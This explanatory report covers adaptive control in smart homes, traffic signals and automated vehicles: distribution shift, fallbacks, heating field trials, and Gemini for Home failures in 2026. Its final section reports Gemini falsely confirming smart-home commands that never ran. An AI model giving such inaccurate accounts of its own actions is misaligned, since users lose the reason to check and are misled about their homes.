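# Adaptive AI in smart homes, traffic control and autonomous vehicles: reliability and safety in changing environments

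## How adaptive control works and why changed conditions defeat it

An adaptive controller changes its outputs in response to measured conditions. The output is heat in a heated building, the length of the green light on each approach at a junction, and steering, throttle and braking in a self-driving car. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive such a car an automated driving system (ADS). Every adaptive controller follows a policy, a rule that maps its measurements to its outputs. Engineers write some policies by hand and obtain others through machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

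Adaptive control is about seventy years old as an engineering field, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes its goal as controlling uncertain dynamic systems in real time. Controllers have to adapt because nobody can list in advance every draught, traffic jam or set of roadworks. This uncertainty also makes them hard to keep safe, because designers and testers work with a sample of conditions, and a controller that does well on that sample may do badly outside it.

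### The control loop

A controller senses, estimates, decides and acts, then repeats the cycle. A heating system may take minutes to complete one cycle, while a car needs to complete many each second.

| Step | Heated room | Signalled junction | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | A thermometer reads 19 °C | Detectors register vehicles in each lane | Cameras, radar and laser scanners record the surroundings |
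| Estimate | How fast the room is losing heat | How long each queue is | Where the car is, what is near it and where those things are heading |
| Decide | How much heat to supply | Which approach gets the next green | A path and a speed for the next few seconds |
| Act | A valve opens | The lights change | The car steers, brakes or accelerates |

The car column follows the usual division of driving into perceiving, making decisions and executing them, which the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) describes as a continuous flow. For the junction, *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version. The state *s* is an observation such as the queue lengths. The action *a* is the set of traffic movements given a green light together. A transition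 function, P(s′|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s′. The controller is not given this function, which depends on how many vehicles arrive, how fast they go and how their drivers behave.

Estimation is the least visible step, and a room shows what it involves. Let *T* be the room temperature, *T*ₒ the temperature outdoors, *h* the warming that the heater supplies in degrees per hour, and *k* the rate at which the room leaks heat. Then, roughly,

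rate of change of *T* = *h* − *k*(*T* − *T*ₒ).

At 20 °C indoors, 0 °C outdoors and *k* = 0.1 per hour, the room loses 2 degrees an hour, so a heater that supplies 2 degrees an hour holds it steady. No sensor measures *k*, so the controller needs a value that is either set by the installer or estimated from past temperature changes. Model predictive control, which chooses each action by simulating the next hours or seconds with a model, depends heavily on such values.

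Testing a controller on recordings can mislead because each action the controller takes alters the next measurement. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company (robotaxis are taxis that an ADS drives with nobody at the wheel), compares replaying recorded data to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react. Engineers call this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles respond when the car brakes or swerves, and the car must then deal with their response.

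### Three meanings of "adaptive"

In everyday use, "adaptive" often describes a system that adjusts its output to conditions by following a fixed rule. A plain thermostat is adaptive in this sense, and so is a car whose neural network turns camera images into steering, as long as the network's weights stay the same from one trip to the next.

Control engineers use "adaptive" more strictly, for a system that re-estimates or relearns part of its own rule while in service. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes this as a sequence of updates that compute new parameter values from incoming data. Suppose someone opens a window in the room described above and *k* rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The room now loses 6 degrees an hour, and a heater set from the old value lets it cool at 4 degrees an hour at first. A controller that re-estimates *k* will find the new value and raise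 the heat. But if the window closes once the room is back at 20 °C, the estimate is too high, and the room warms at 4 degrees an hour until the controller corrects it again.

That is a nuisance in a bedroom but can be fatal in an aircraft. According to *Regret Analysis* (2025), engineers at first used rules of thumb to tune controllers in operation and called the result "adaptive", and an experimental X-15 aircraft with this type of controller crashed fatally in 1967. *Regret Analysis* also notes that in adaptive control, unlike ordinary online learning from a stream of data, the current parameter estimates influence the data that arrive next. A bad estimate can therefore cause bad behaviour, which then shapes later data. For this reason, engineers have to prove that the signals in the control loop stay within bounds before they assess how well the controller performs.

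"Adaptive" can also describe a product that its maker updates from fleet data. The vehicles record events, the maker retrains the policy on its own computers, and the fleet receives a new version. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends that cars prioritize recording events such as emergency braking and close encounters. It also recommends that developers link each candidate version to known data and settings, test it offline, and release it gradually with a way to roll it back. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a cycle, in which a simulator trains and tests the driving software and a "Critic" evaluates its performance and looks for weaknesses. *AdaptAV* (2026) proposes shortening the cycle by having a large, accurate model in the cloud continuously guide the retraining of the small vision model in the car, which comes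 close to learning in service.

Deployed road vehicles mostly combine a fixed policy in the car with updates from the maker. In May 2023 a United Nations working party on vehicle rules discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from CLEPA and OICA, the trade bodies of parts suppliers and carmakers. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union called the paper's sequence of development, testing, freezing and deployment good practice, and advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that if each car learned on its own, its safety would depend on how its owner used it, whereas a fleet should behave consistently. They prefer regular offline updates, modelled on periodic vehicle inspections.

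The International Transport Forum, by contrast, describes the AI code in automated vehicles as neither stable nor fixed, and warns that it may rewrite itself after certification. It cites no vehicle on the road that does this, and the warning matches what learning software could do more closely than what the industry says it does. There is less public evidence on heating and traffic signals, but Taschin and colleagues report that the adoption of signal controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning "has not been forthcoming", and name changed traffic conditions as a main obstacle.

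The risk remains when the learning moves from the car to its maker. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulated the update process with two learned planners. A planner is the component that turns a description of surrounding objects into a path for the car. The team continued to train each planner on real driving logs, one group of scenarios at a time, and compared it with its starting version. The core suite had 24 runs, covering four training methods, and a closed-loop test on 64 twenty-second scenarios. No training method measurably improved on the starting version in closed loop. In the worst run, the driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.318, and the planner failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it had passed before. When the team mixed stored examples from earlier groups into the training, the same planner kept its score with the scenarios in the same order, though it failed one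 scenario it had passed before and passed two it had failed. Open-loop tests also showed the collapse in the worst run, but they were misleading about the other planner. Its open-loop error improved on the starting version in 6 of 12 runs, while its closed-loop score was worse in all 12.

Li and colleagues used rearranged public logs, not fleet data from any company, so their results don't show how often commercial updates fail. The results do support Ullrich and colleagues' general argument that retraining changes the model's behaviour and makes earlier validation obsolete.

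### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions covered by a system's design, training or tests and those it encounters in use. Taschin and colleagues write this as P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_test(X,Y), where X is the input to a controller, Y is the output it should give, and P is their joint probability in training or in use. Training finds the parameters with the lowest expected error under P_train, but these are not guaranteed to be the best, or even acceptable, under P_test. Their example is a signal controller trained at a junction where most traffic runs north–south. When it is used at a junction where most traffic runs east–west, queues grow even though the software is working as trained.

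Fog reduces the contrast of camera images, but the lane and the car ahead are where they would be on a clear day. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. More data often helps with this kind of shift, if someone can collect it.

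An open window or a wet road changes the dynamics, so the same action in the same state has a different result (formally, P(s′|s,a) has changed). When tyre grip halves, braking distance from a given speed roughly doubles, even if the scene looks much the same to the camera. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that most work on shift in driving concerns perception (weather, light and sensors), and little of it covers how altered vehicle dynamics affect planning. At junctions, the cause may be out of sight. A detector registers the same ten waiting cars whether or not a concert has just ended two streets away, but traffic over the next five minutes will be very different if it has.

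The correct response to the same input can also change. This is called concept shift, a change in P(Y|X). For example, a vehicle normally goes at a green light, but it must stop if a police officer in the junction holds up a hand. Whether this counts as concept shift depends on the controller's input. If the input includes the officer and the gesture, the scene is a rare input that training examples could cover. If the perception software passes on only "pedestrian, standing", the planner receives the same input for an officer and a bystander, and further training on that input will not enable it to distinguish them.

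These boundaries are loose in practice. Taschin and colleagues, for example, classify the concert as concept shift because the same observation now leads to a different future. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues that recognising a shift is more important than classifying it. That is reasonable for a moving car, which should probably slow down whichever kind of shift it meets. But engineers who have to repair the fault afterwards need the distinction, since training on foggy images will not correct a planner's assumptions about grip.

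Some shift can be measured in ordinary operation. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared logs from real automated vehicles running the same software. A classifier used to distinguish one week's scenes from another's in the same region was right 53.4% of the time, slightly better than chance. Differences between regions were larger. The paper cautions that a detectable shift in scenes may not affect every performance measure equally.

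### When rare scenes become common

A controller's overall error rate can rise steeply even when its error rate in each kind of scene stays the same. Suppose that a controller errs in 0.01% of ordinary scenes and in 20% of rare ones, and let *r* be the share of scenes that are rare. Its overall error rate is

(1 − *r*) × 0.01% + *r* × 20%.

On a normal day, rare scenes make up 0.1% of the total, and the formula gives an error rate of about 0.03%. If a storm or similar event raises their share to 30%, the error rate becomes about 6%, two hundred times as high, although the controller is unchanged.

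The figure of 0.03% was accurate for the days on which testers measured it. A random sample of 10,000 scenes from normal conditions would contain about ten rare scenes, with two errors among them, which is too few to estimate the 20% reliably. More test driving improves the estimate only slowly. The International Transport Forum notes that even billions of test kilometres would not guarantee that nearly all safety-relevant events had occurred, and Waymo says it simulates rare events partly because it is impossible to find every edge case on the road. Engineers can choose *r* in a simulation, but they can only include events they have thought of.

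### Fallback

A fallback is what a system does when it cannot operate normally. A heating controller that loses its sensor can revert to a fixed schedule. The room may be too warm or too cold for some hours, which is seldom dangerous except for a frail occupant in a cold spell. A signal controller can switch to flashing red, which drivers in the United States treat as a stop sign. Traffic slows down, and drivers, who can see the junction, decide who goes next.

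A moving car has no equally harmless state to return to. If it stops in a live lane, it becomes an obstacle to the vehicles behind it, perhaps including an ambulance. Reaching the hard shoulder would be safer, but the car then has to find a gap, change lanes and detect the edge of the road, possibly with the sensors or software that have just failed. Remote assistance, in which off-site staff answer the system's queries but do not steer the car, takes time and needs a working connection.

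The terminology for fallbacks allows poor solutions. SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), uses "minimal risk condition" for the state that a fallback should reach. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2022) calls the term ambiguous. Ullrich and colleagues list a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres whose title includes the "in-lane stop". A car can therefore carry out a recognised fallback correctly and still block the road.

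### Operational design domains and recalls

One way to reduce distribution shift is to restrict an ADS to an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which it may drive. J3016, as quoted in ACT Research's *What is Operational Design Domain*, describes these as the "specific conditions" for which designers intended the system. According to guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium under SAE, the manufacturer sets these limits based on the technology, its business model and the risk. It can exclude snow or motorways, but encounters with police officers at junctions are harder to exclude because they may happen on any approved street in fine weather.

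In the United States, manufacturers must correct safety defects found after release through a recall. They must notify owners and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and provide a free remedy, while NHTSA monitors the work. The remedy can be an over-the-air software update, though such an update is a recall only if it fixes a safety problem (Stanford CIS, 2024). In 2021, Tesla updated its Autopilot driver assistance to recognise parked emergency vehicles better but did not file a recall. NHTSA replied that an over-the-air update that mitigates an unreasonable safety risk requires a recall notice (Fortune, 2021). Owners must receive a letter by first-class mail even when the new software is already in the car, according to Bloomberg Law's *Over the Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers*. A recall of several thousand robotaxis may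 therefore consist of a software change and filings, without any car going to a workshop.

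## Heating and cooling: learned controllers tried in real buildings

Testing an adaptive controller in a building is fairly low-risk because rooms warm and cool over hours, most mistakes cause slight discomfort or waste a little energy, and operators can switch back to the old thermostat if a trial goes badly. Even so, trials are rare. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, counted 2,892 papers on the two methods in buildings, and only 4% of them focused on trials in real ones.

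### One room and three controllers

The room equation used earlier treats a room as a single store of heat that leaks to the outdoors. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning), give it with extra terms for sunshine and for the heat from people and equipment. Without those terms it is

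*C* d*T*/d*t* = (*T*ₒ − *T*)/*R* + *P*.

*C* is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, *R* is the resistance of the walls and windows to heat flow, and *P* is the heater's output. The earlier leak rate *k* is 1/(*RC*).

Take *C* = 2 kWh/K, *R* = 5 K/kW, a 6 kW heater and 0 °C outside. At full power the room would eventually settle at *R* × *P* = 30 °C, and the time it needs to warm from 15 to 20 °C is

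*t* = *RC* × ln[(30 − 15)/(30 − 20)] = 10 × ln 1.5 ≈ 4 hours.

An installer who knows this can write a **fixed schedule**: off at 10 pm, no lower than 15 °C overnight, full power from 3 am, 20 °C at 7 am. The schedule uses about 30.5 kWh, 15% less than the 36 kWh needed to hold the room at 20 °C all night. But the start time is right only when it is around freezing outside. At 10 °C outdoors the warm-up takes a little over two hours, so the room is ready far too early. At −5 °C it takes seven hours, so the room is still below 20 °C at 7 am.

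**Model predictive control** repeatedly recalculates when to start heating. As Nagy, Henze and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management*, the controller estimates the building's current state from measurements and fetches a forecast. It then uses its model to find the heating plan with the lowest cost over the coming hours or days, within the temperature limits. It carries out only the first step of that plan, then measures again and makes a new one. In the example room, a forecast of −5 °C would move the start of heating from 3 am to midnight.

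**Reinforcement learning** does most of its calculation beforehand. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, set out a complete example for cooling a test room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The state consisted of the time of day, the sunshine, and the temperature and humidity indoors and out. Every 15 minutes in the daytime the controller chose one of four actions, which combined two positions of the damper that lets in outdoor air (20% or fully open) with two temperatures for the chilled water (6.7 or 10 °C). After each step it received

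reward = −(energy used in kWh) − 2.5 × (degrees outside the range 21–22.5 °C).

The second term is the comfort penalty, which applied from 6 am to 10 pm. A step that used 0.2 kWh and left the room at 23 °C scored −0.2 − 1.25 = −1.45. Using 0.25 kWh and keeping the room in range would have scored −0.25. Training produced a neural network that estimates the total future reward for each action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. In use, the controller compares the estimates for the four actions and takes the action with the highest.

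A comfort penalty discourages discomfort but does not rule it out. Nagy and colleagues point out that model predictive control can include temperature limits in the optimisation, while reinforcement learning handles them only through the reward, so one should expect some violations. Model predictive control also violates its limits when its model is wrong.

Suppose that someone leaves the windows open and *R* falls to 2. The heater can then hold the room at 2 × 6 = 12 °C at most. A room that starts at 15 °C cools to about 13 °C after four hours, even with the heater at full power. A learned rule to start heating four hours ahead is useless, because it worked only with the windows closed. Model predictive control that still assumed *R* = 5 would measure 13 °C and predict that the room would reach 20 °C in another five hours. A controller that re-estimated *R* would detect that the heater could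 not reach the target, but it could only alert somebody.

### What the trials measured

Nagy and colleagues describe an early field trial of reinforcement learning in buildings, from before the rise of deep learning in 2012. Reinforcement learning produced effective strategies but could not outperform model predictive control. The newer trials differ widely in design.

Guo and colleagues furnished their 60 m² test room as an office and used heated mannequins in place of six workers. They trained the controller in a simulator calibrated to the room. Liu, Balaji and colleagues (2022), in *Safe HVAC Control via Batch Reinforcement Learning*, trained theirs on a year of records from fifteen rooms in a campus building, without a simulator. They ran it in laboratory and office rooms on three floors. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement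 Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both methods for a month each in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. The controllers adjusted the target temperature on the heat pump's thermostat.

| Trial | Usable length | Compared with | Energy saved | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, test room, reinforcement learning | 9 days, August–October 2023 | Fixed rules, 22 days | 16.8% on mild days, barely any on hot days | Kept on mild days, lost on a hot day |
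| Liu and colleagues, campus rooms, reinforcement learning | About a week per room, autumn 2021 | The building's own rules in past weeks with similar weather | 16.7% | Average of 0.31 from ideal, against 0.163 under the old rules |
| Mulayim and colleagues, house, model predictive control | 23 days, early 2023 | Constant target temperature, 65 days | 18.1% | 9.9% of people predicted to be dissatisfied, against 7.3% |
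| Mulayim and colleagues, house, reinforcement learning | 23 days, early 2025 | The same 65 days | 20.9% | 13.5% predicted to be dissatisfied; three complaints |

The four savings are similar in size, but part of the saving in the house came from keeping it colder. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C in the comparison period, 19.1 °C under model predictive control and 18.3 °C under reinforcement learning, while the occupants said they preferred 19.5 °C on average. When Mulayim and colleagues compared days with the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the savings fell to 11.3% and 8.0%, and the gap between the two methods was not statistically significant. The headline figures are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 38.3% for the 20.9% saving.

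On a typical cold day, reinforcement learning kept the house one to two degrees below the occupants' preference and used 79.4 kWh, compared with 92.9 kWh on a similar day without it. At the reward function's price of $0.15 per kWh, the difference in energy was worth about $2 for the whole day, which did not make up for the $3 subtracted for every hour that the house was one degree off target. However, the reward affected the controller's actions only indirectly, by gradually adjusting a set of internal weights, and most of these were still changing when the month ended.

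In the campus rooms, the saving also came with less comfort. Liu and colleagues used an index that runs from −3 (cold) to 3 (hot), where values between −0.5 and 0.5 count as comfortable. The average under their controller stayed inside that range but was almost twice as far from the ideal as under the old rules. The index was predicted by a statistical model whose typical error on a public data set was about one point, as large as the whole comfortable range.

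*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) describes another weakness of trials in single rooms. If a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, which then need more heating. Khabbazi and Kircher simulated five cold days in a building where an advanced controller ran a quarter of the floor area. That quarter cost $1.83 less to heat, an apparent saving of 18%, but the rest of the building cost $1.21 more. The saving for the whole building was $0.62 on a bill of $40.66, or 1.5%.

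When prices change slowly, the ratio of the overestimate to the true saving is α₁₂/α₁₀, where α₁₂ is how easily heat passes between the room and its neighbours and α₁₀ is how easily it passes between the room and the outdoors. For a room with no outside wall, the ratio is infinite and none of the apparent saving is real. Of 80 papers on trials in commercial buildings, 46 described trials that controlled only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly corrected the savings for this overestimate. Liu and colleagues also controlled individual rooms, so their 16.7% saving may be too high for the whole building.

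Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the trials in their review used methods that could give unreliable estimates. In the remaining 29%, savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, weighted by the length of the experiment. These averages combine trials of model predictive control and reinforcement learning. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier trials of reinforcement learning in homes, with a total of 43 days of testing.

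In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on a simulation of an occupied home, then ran it in the home for part of a heating season with no further learning. Underfloor heating is hard to control because the floor responds slowly and keeps giving off heat after the valve has closed. The controller adjusted both the valves and the temperature of the water from the heat pump, and kept the home within the set comfort limits. Most of the team work for Georg Fischer, which is developing the controller commercially. The team says there are almost no commercial controllers of this kind so far.

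### Between the simulator and the building

Manjavacas and colleagues show that a policy can still work when moved from a simulator to a real home, but Liu and colleagues found that simulator results can be misleading. Before their campus trial, they compared their method with two published rivals in a simulator built from the building's records, and both rivals did better than their own method. In the real rooms, the rivals used 10% and 81% more energy than the old rules, and their average comfort index was outside the comfortable range. Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to randomness, because the same action always produced the same response in their simulator but not in the building.

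The hot-day failure in Berkeley shows how this can happen within a single afternoon. In the morning the controller saved energy by letting in outdoor air and running the chilled water at the warmer setting. As the day grew hotter, this no longer cooled the room enough, but the controller failed to switch to colder water. After an hour, a separate safety rule made the switch. Guo and colleagues could not establish the cause, because the policy is a neural network whose choices are hard to interpret, but they offer three possible explanations. The training covered four selected days and may have included too little hot weather. The simulator may rarely or never have produced the situation that arose, in which both the room and its supply air were too warm. Or the training may not have settled on a good policy, since its results varied between runs.

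Weather is the easiest of these gaps to foresee. Liu and colleagues' controller did worse when trained on records from only the season of the trial than when trained on a full year, even though the single season matched the test weather more closely. The full year contained a wider variety of situations and actions. But in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues (2025) trained controllers on only two weeks of July weather, and these still beat the building's standard schedule in tests that ran into November. The controllers were trained and tested in the same simulator, however, so only the weather changed.

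Sensors can cause problems even when they work. In the Indiana house, the learning software read the temperature in the return-air duct, while the thermostat used a sensor elsewhere. The thermostat's sensor often reached the target temperature first, so the thermostat switched the heating off early and the software learned from misleading data. Its estimate of how strongly sunshine warms the house drifted below zero, as if the sun cooled it. A faulty sensor would be worse, because the comfort penalty depends on the same reading. If a sensor reads two degrees high, the controller holds the room at 18 °C, records 20 °C and receives no penalty.

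Lost commands are a problem mainly for controllers that keep learning while in use. Failures in measurement or outside online services interrupted the reinforcement learning trial in Indiana five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues explain that if a command never reaches the thermostat but the log records it as carried out, the software learns a false connection between the action and what happened next. A controller with a fixed model loses only that action. The researchers recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data. An override by a resident or caretaker would corrupt the data in the same way if the log recorded the controller's command instead of the setting actually in force.

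The people in a room heat it directly. The mannequins in Berkeley gave off up to 120 watts each and followed a fixed daily timetable, which real visitors don't. Ten extra people at 120 watts each would add 1.2 kW to the example room and, if they stayed long enough, make it 6 °C warmer. Liu and colleagues had no occupancy sensors and assumed that every room was always full.

### Learning from the building's own records

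Offline learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, is one way to avoid the simulator. The software learns a policy from stored records without trying anything out during training, so occupants don't get cold while it learns. Most large buildings already have such records, which mostly show sensible behaviour because the old controller produced them.

The difficulty lies in actions that the old controller never took. Many methods estimate the value of an action as

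reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. To find the best action, the software compares its estimates for all of them, including those missing from the records. Some of these estimates will be too high by chance, and the software tends to pick exactly those. A controller that learns in service would try the action and discover the mistake. Offline, nothing corrects it, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, call this extrapolation error.

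Liu and colleagues dealt with it by keeping the new policy close to the old one. Their controller considered only actions similar to those in the records, with small adjustments, and training penalised abrupt changes in the policy. When they allowed adjustments four times as large, the controller performed poorly for most of the week. These restrictions mean the controller can improve only a little on what the building already did. It also needs records of the rooms it will control. In rooms missing from the data, it failed to compensate for the weather, and its reward rose and fell with the outdoor temperature.

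In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that offline learning needs some examples of poor control, which they created by adding random noise to the actions. In an occupied building, this would mean running the heating slightly wrong on purpose, which Mulayim and colleagues chose not to do. Their reinforcement learning controller therefore first learned from records with mostly constant target temperatures, and they name this as a likely reason why it had difficulty estimating how the house behaves.

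Off-policy evaluation uses the same records for a different purpose, which is to estimate how well a new policy would perform before anyone runs it. A common approach gives each recorded outcome a weight,

π_new(*a*|*s*) / π_old(*a*|*s*),

the probability that the new policy would take that action in that state, divided by the probability that the old one did. Outcomes that the new policy would bring about more often then count for more. Ordinary building controllers make this impractical because they follow fixed rules. In a given state they always take the same action, and for every other action the records contain no outcomes to weight.

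*Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a study listed by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, fitted a model of the building to its records and tested new policies on the model. It also refitted the model to resampled data to measure the uncertainty. In a simulation with ten policies, the estimates were off by an average of 1.84% for energy and 14.1% for comfort, which matters more to the people inside. The policies had learned by imitation, so they probably stayed close to the behaviour in the records. Policies that departed further from it would be harder to evaluate.

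Neither method can give information about conditions that never occurred. If the example room's windows stayed shut all winter, four hours of preheating will appear to be enough both in offline learning and in an evaluation on the same records.

### When a simpler controller will do

A learned controller's energy saving depends on what it replaces. In Berkeley, the comparison rules kept the outdoor-air damper at 20% and the chilled water at 6.7 °C throughout the working day. The learned controller saved energy on mild days by opening the damper and using warmer water. A simple rule that opened the damper whenever it was cool outside might have saved much of the same energy, but the experiment did not include one. In Indiana, the learned controller was compared with a constant target temperature, although an ordinary programmable thermostat can lower the temperature at night.

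Goldfeder and colleagues tested how much of a learned policy a plain schedule could reproduce. They recorded the controller's actions in simulation and averaged them over blocks of time. With blocks of up to eight hours, the schedule performed almost as well as the controller. Even a single setting averaged over a whole week beat the standard schedule, which they took as a sign that the standard schedule was poor. The test somewhat favored the averaged schedules, because each ran in the same weather as the recorded controller.

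Nagy and colleagues, who are generally hopeful about reinforcement learning, cite a simulation of a medium-sized office in which an industry guideline for rule-based control matched the two advanced methods it was compared with on energy use. They call it "a fool's errand" to have software rediscover rules that experts have already worked out. They think learning is worthwhile where planning ahead helps, for example when electricity prices change during the day or a building can store heat.

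Cost strengthens the case for simple control in homes. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their controllers in another house would take about six engineer-days for reinforcement learning and nine for model predictive control. One engineer-day could cost more than $1,000, as much as a typical home would save in several years. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed reported or discussed costs of this kind.

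A building can combine learned and conventional control. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe arrangements in which learned software only sets targets or tunes an existing controller, while a conventional loop still operates the valves and fans. If the learned software fails, the loop can go back to a fixed target.

### Cold, heat and frail occupants

Most people in a badly controlled room can put on a jumper, change the setting or leave. Prolonged cold or heat is dangerous for people who are very old, very young or ill, especially if they cannot do any of these things or do not notice the temperature.

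The trials measured comfort, not health, and their measures suit healthy adults best. Liu and colleagues calculated their index for someone typing in summer indoor clothing, which doesn't represent a patient in bed well. Mulayim and colleagues asked occupants to fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, which a resident with dementia might not have done. Two of the three complaints came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that hour, so reaching the requested temperature did not guarantee comfort.

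An average can also hide a few very cold hours. A week at 20 °C, except for eight hours at 12 °C on one night, still averages about 19.6 °C. If a reward adds up penalties over time, savings elsewhere can outweigh the penalty for that night. Mulayim and colleagues therefore prohibited both controllers from setting the thermostat below 17 °C. This protects the occupants from a bad decision by the software, but not from a broken heater or an open window, because the limit applies to the thermostat setting rather than the room temperature. With its windows open, the example room would still cool towards 12 °C while the thermostat was set to 17 °C.

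## Voice assistants that run the home: Gemini for Home in 2026

Unlike a learned heating controller, which chooses temperatures on its own, a voice assistant changes them when somebody asks. It can also operate lights, blinds, locks and alarms. Older assistants mostly matched requests against phrasings their makers had anticipated. Newer ones pass requests to a large language model, which can interpret wording nobody programmed in.

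According to Google's *Gemini for Home*, the assistant of the same name will gradually replace Google Assistant on existing speakers and displays. Early access began in October 2025. In May 2026, Google moved the assistant to a newer model, Gemini 3.1, which can carry out several commands given in one sentence (Google, 2026). The assistant is adaptive mainly because Google keeps updating it, so a speaker can behave differently from one week to the next without its owner changing anything.

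### From a spoken request to a device

Suppose that someone says "set the bedroom to 20 degrees". In outline, the request passes through six links.

| Link | What should happen | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A microphone picks up the request and software recognises the words | The microphone picks up the television instead |
| Language model | The model works out what the person wants | It takes "20" for a time |
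| Tool call | The model writes a structured command | It names the living-room thermostat |
| Cloud service | Servers pass the command to the device | The servers are down |
| Device | The thermostat stores the new target and starts the heating | Its battery is flat |
| Confirmation | The assistant tells the person what happened | It replies "done" when nothing has changed |

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a home-assistant benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, writes a tool call as *d*.*s*(*p*), where *d* is the device, *s* is one of its operations and *p* is the value, as in bedroom_thermostat.set_temperature(20). The model only produces this text, and ordinary software has to carry out the command. The model also writes the spoken reply. Unless the software feeds the device's response back to the model, that reply can describe an action that never happened.

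Users encountered faults at most of these links in 2026. Some speakers picked up Gemini's confirmation of a timer and set a duplicate, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?*. Google lists fixes for mix-ups between morning and evening alarms, and for cases where the assistant wrongly said it could not control lights. It also narrowed the command "turn off the kitchen" so that it now affects only the lights there. In September, voice commands failed for some lights with non-English names, and Google promised a fix within 24 to 48 hours, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs*.

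Small error rates add up along the chain. If each of the six links works 99% of the time and they fail independently, a request succeeds about 94% of the time (0.99⁶).

### Errors, silence and false success

In July 2026, some owners of Google's Nest thermostats lost voice control of them. Their speakers replied, "Sorry, I can't reach the Nest Thermostat right now," so users knew at once that the command had failed. The Google Home phone app still controlled the thermostats, and the user who first reported the fault had voice control back the next day. McNeal (2026) asked Google for comment but reported no reply in *Google Home users lose hands-free control of Nest Thermostats*.

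In the outage that began on the evening of 17 August, devices mostly failed without reporting an error. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again* that speakers did not respond to commands and displays hung on blank screens, for some users for most of 12 hours. The phone app again worked for Schenck's colleagues. Routines (preset sequences of actions) also failed, and some owners reset their devices to no effect, according to Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive*. A failed routine is harder to notice than a failed voice command because nobody may be waiting for it. One Android Central editor did get an error message when he asked for his TV to be turned off, and the repeated command took about 30 seconds to work. Google apologised and said on 18 August that it had resolved the issue, but it gave no detailed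 cause at the time.

Later that month, some speakers did not respond to requests to set alarms for several days. The fault affected both the old Assistant and Gemini, so the language model was probably not the cause. Google announced a fix a few hours after acknowledging the problem, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm*.

In early September, dozens of smartwatch users reported that Gemini said it had carried out their requests to operate lights, air conditioning or a vacuum cleaner when nothing had happened. McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*, notes that the same requests worked from phones and speakers. Google had recently updated Gemini for Home and was due to retire the old Assistant on watches on 4 September, according to ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating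 Users* (2026). Neither article shows that either change caused the fault.

By 18 September Google had said the watches were fixed, but Gemini had begun visibly refusing home commands in some cars, as Horne (2026) reported in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*.

A false report of success is the worst of these failures for someone who relies on the system, because it removes the reason to check. Let *q* be the share of commands that fail and *f* the share of those failures that the assistant reports as successes. When the assistant says "done", the probability that nothing happened is

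*qf* / (1 − *q* + *qf*).

When *q* = 5%, every "done" is true if *f* = 0, but one in twenty is false if *f* = 1, and the false confirmations sound the same as the true ones.

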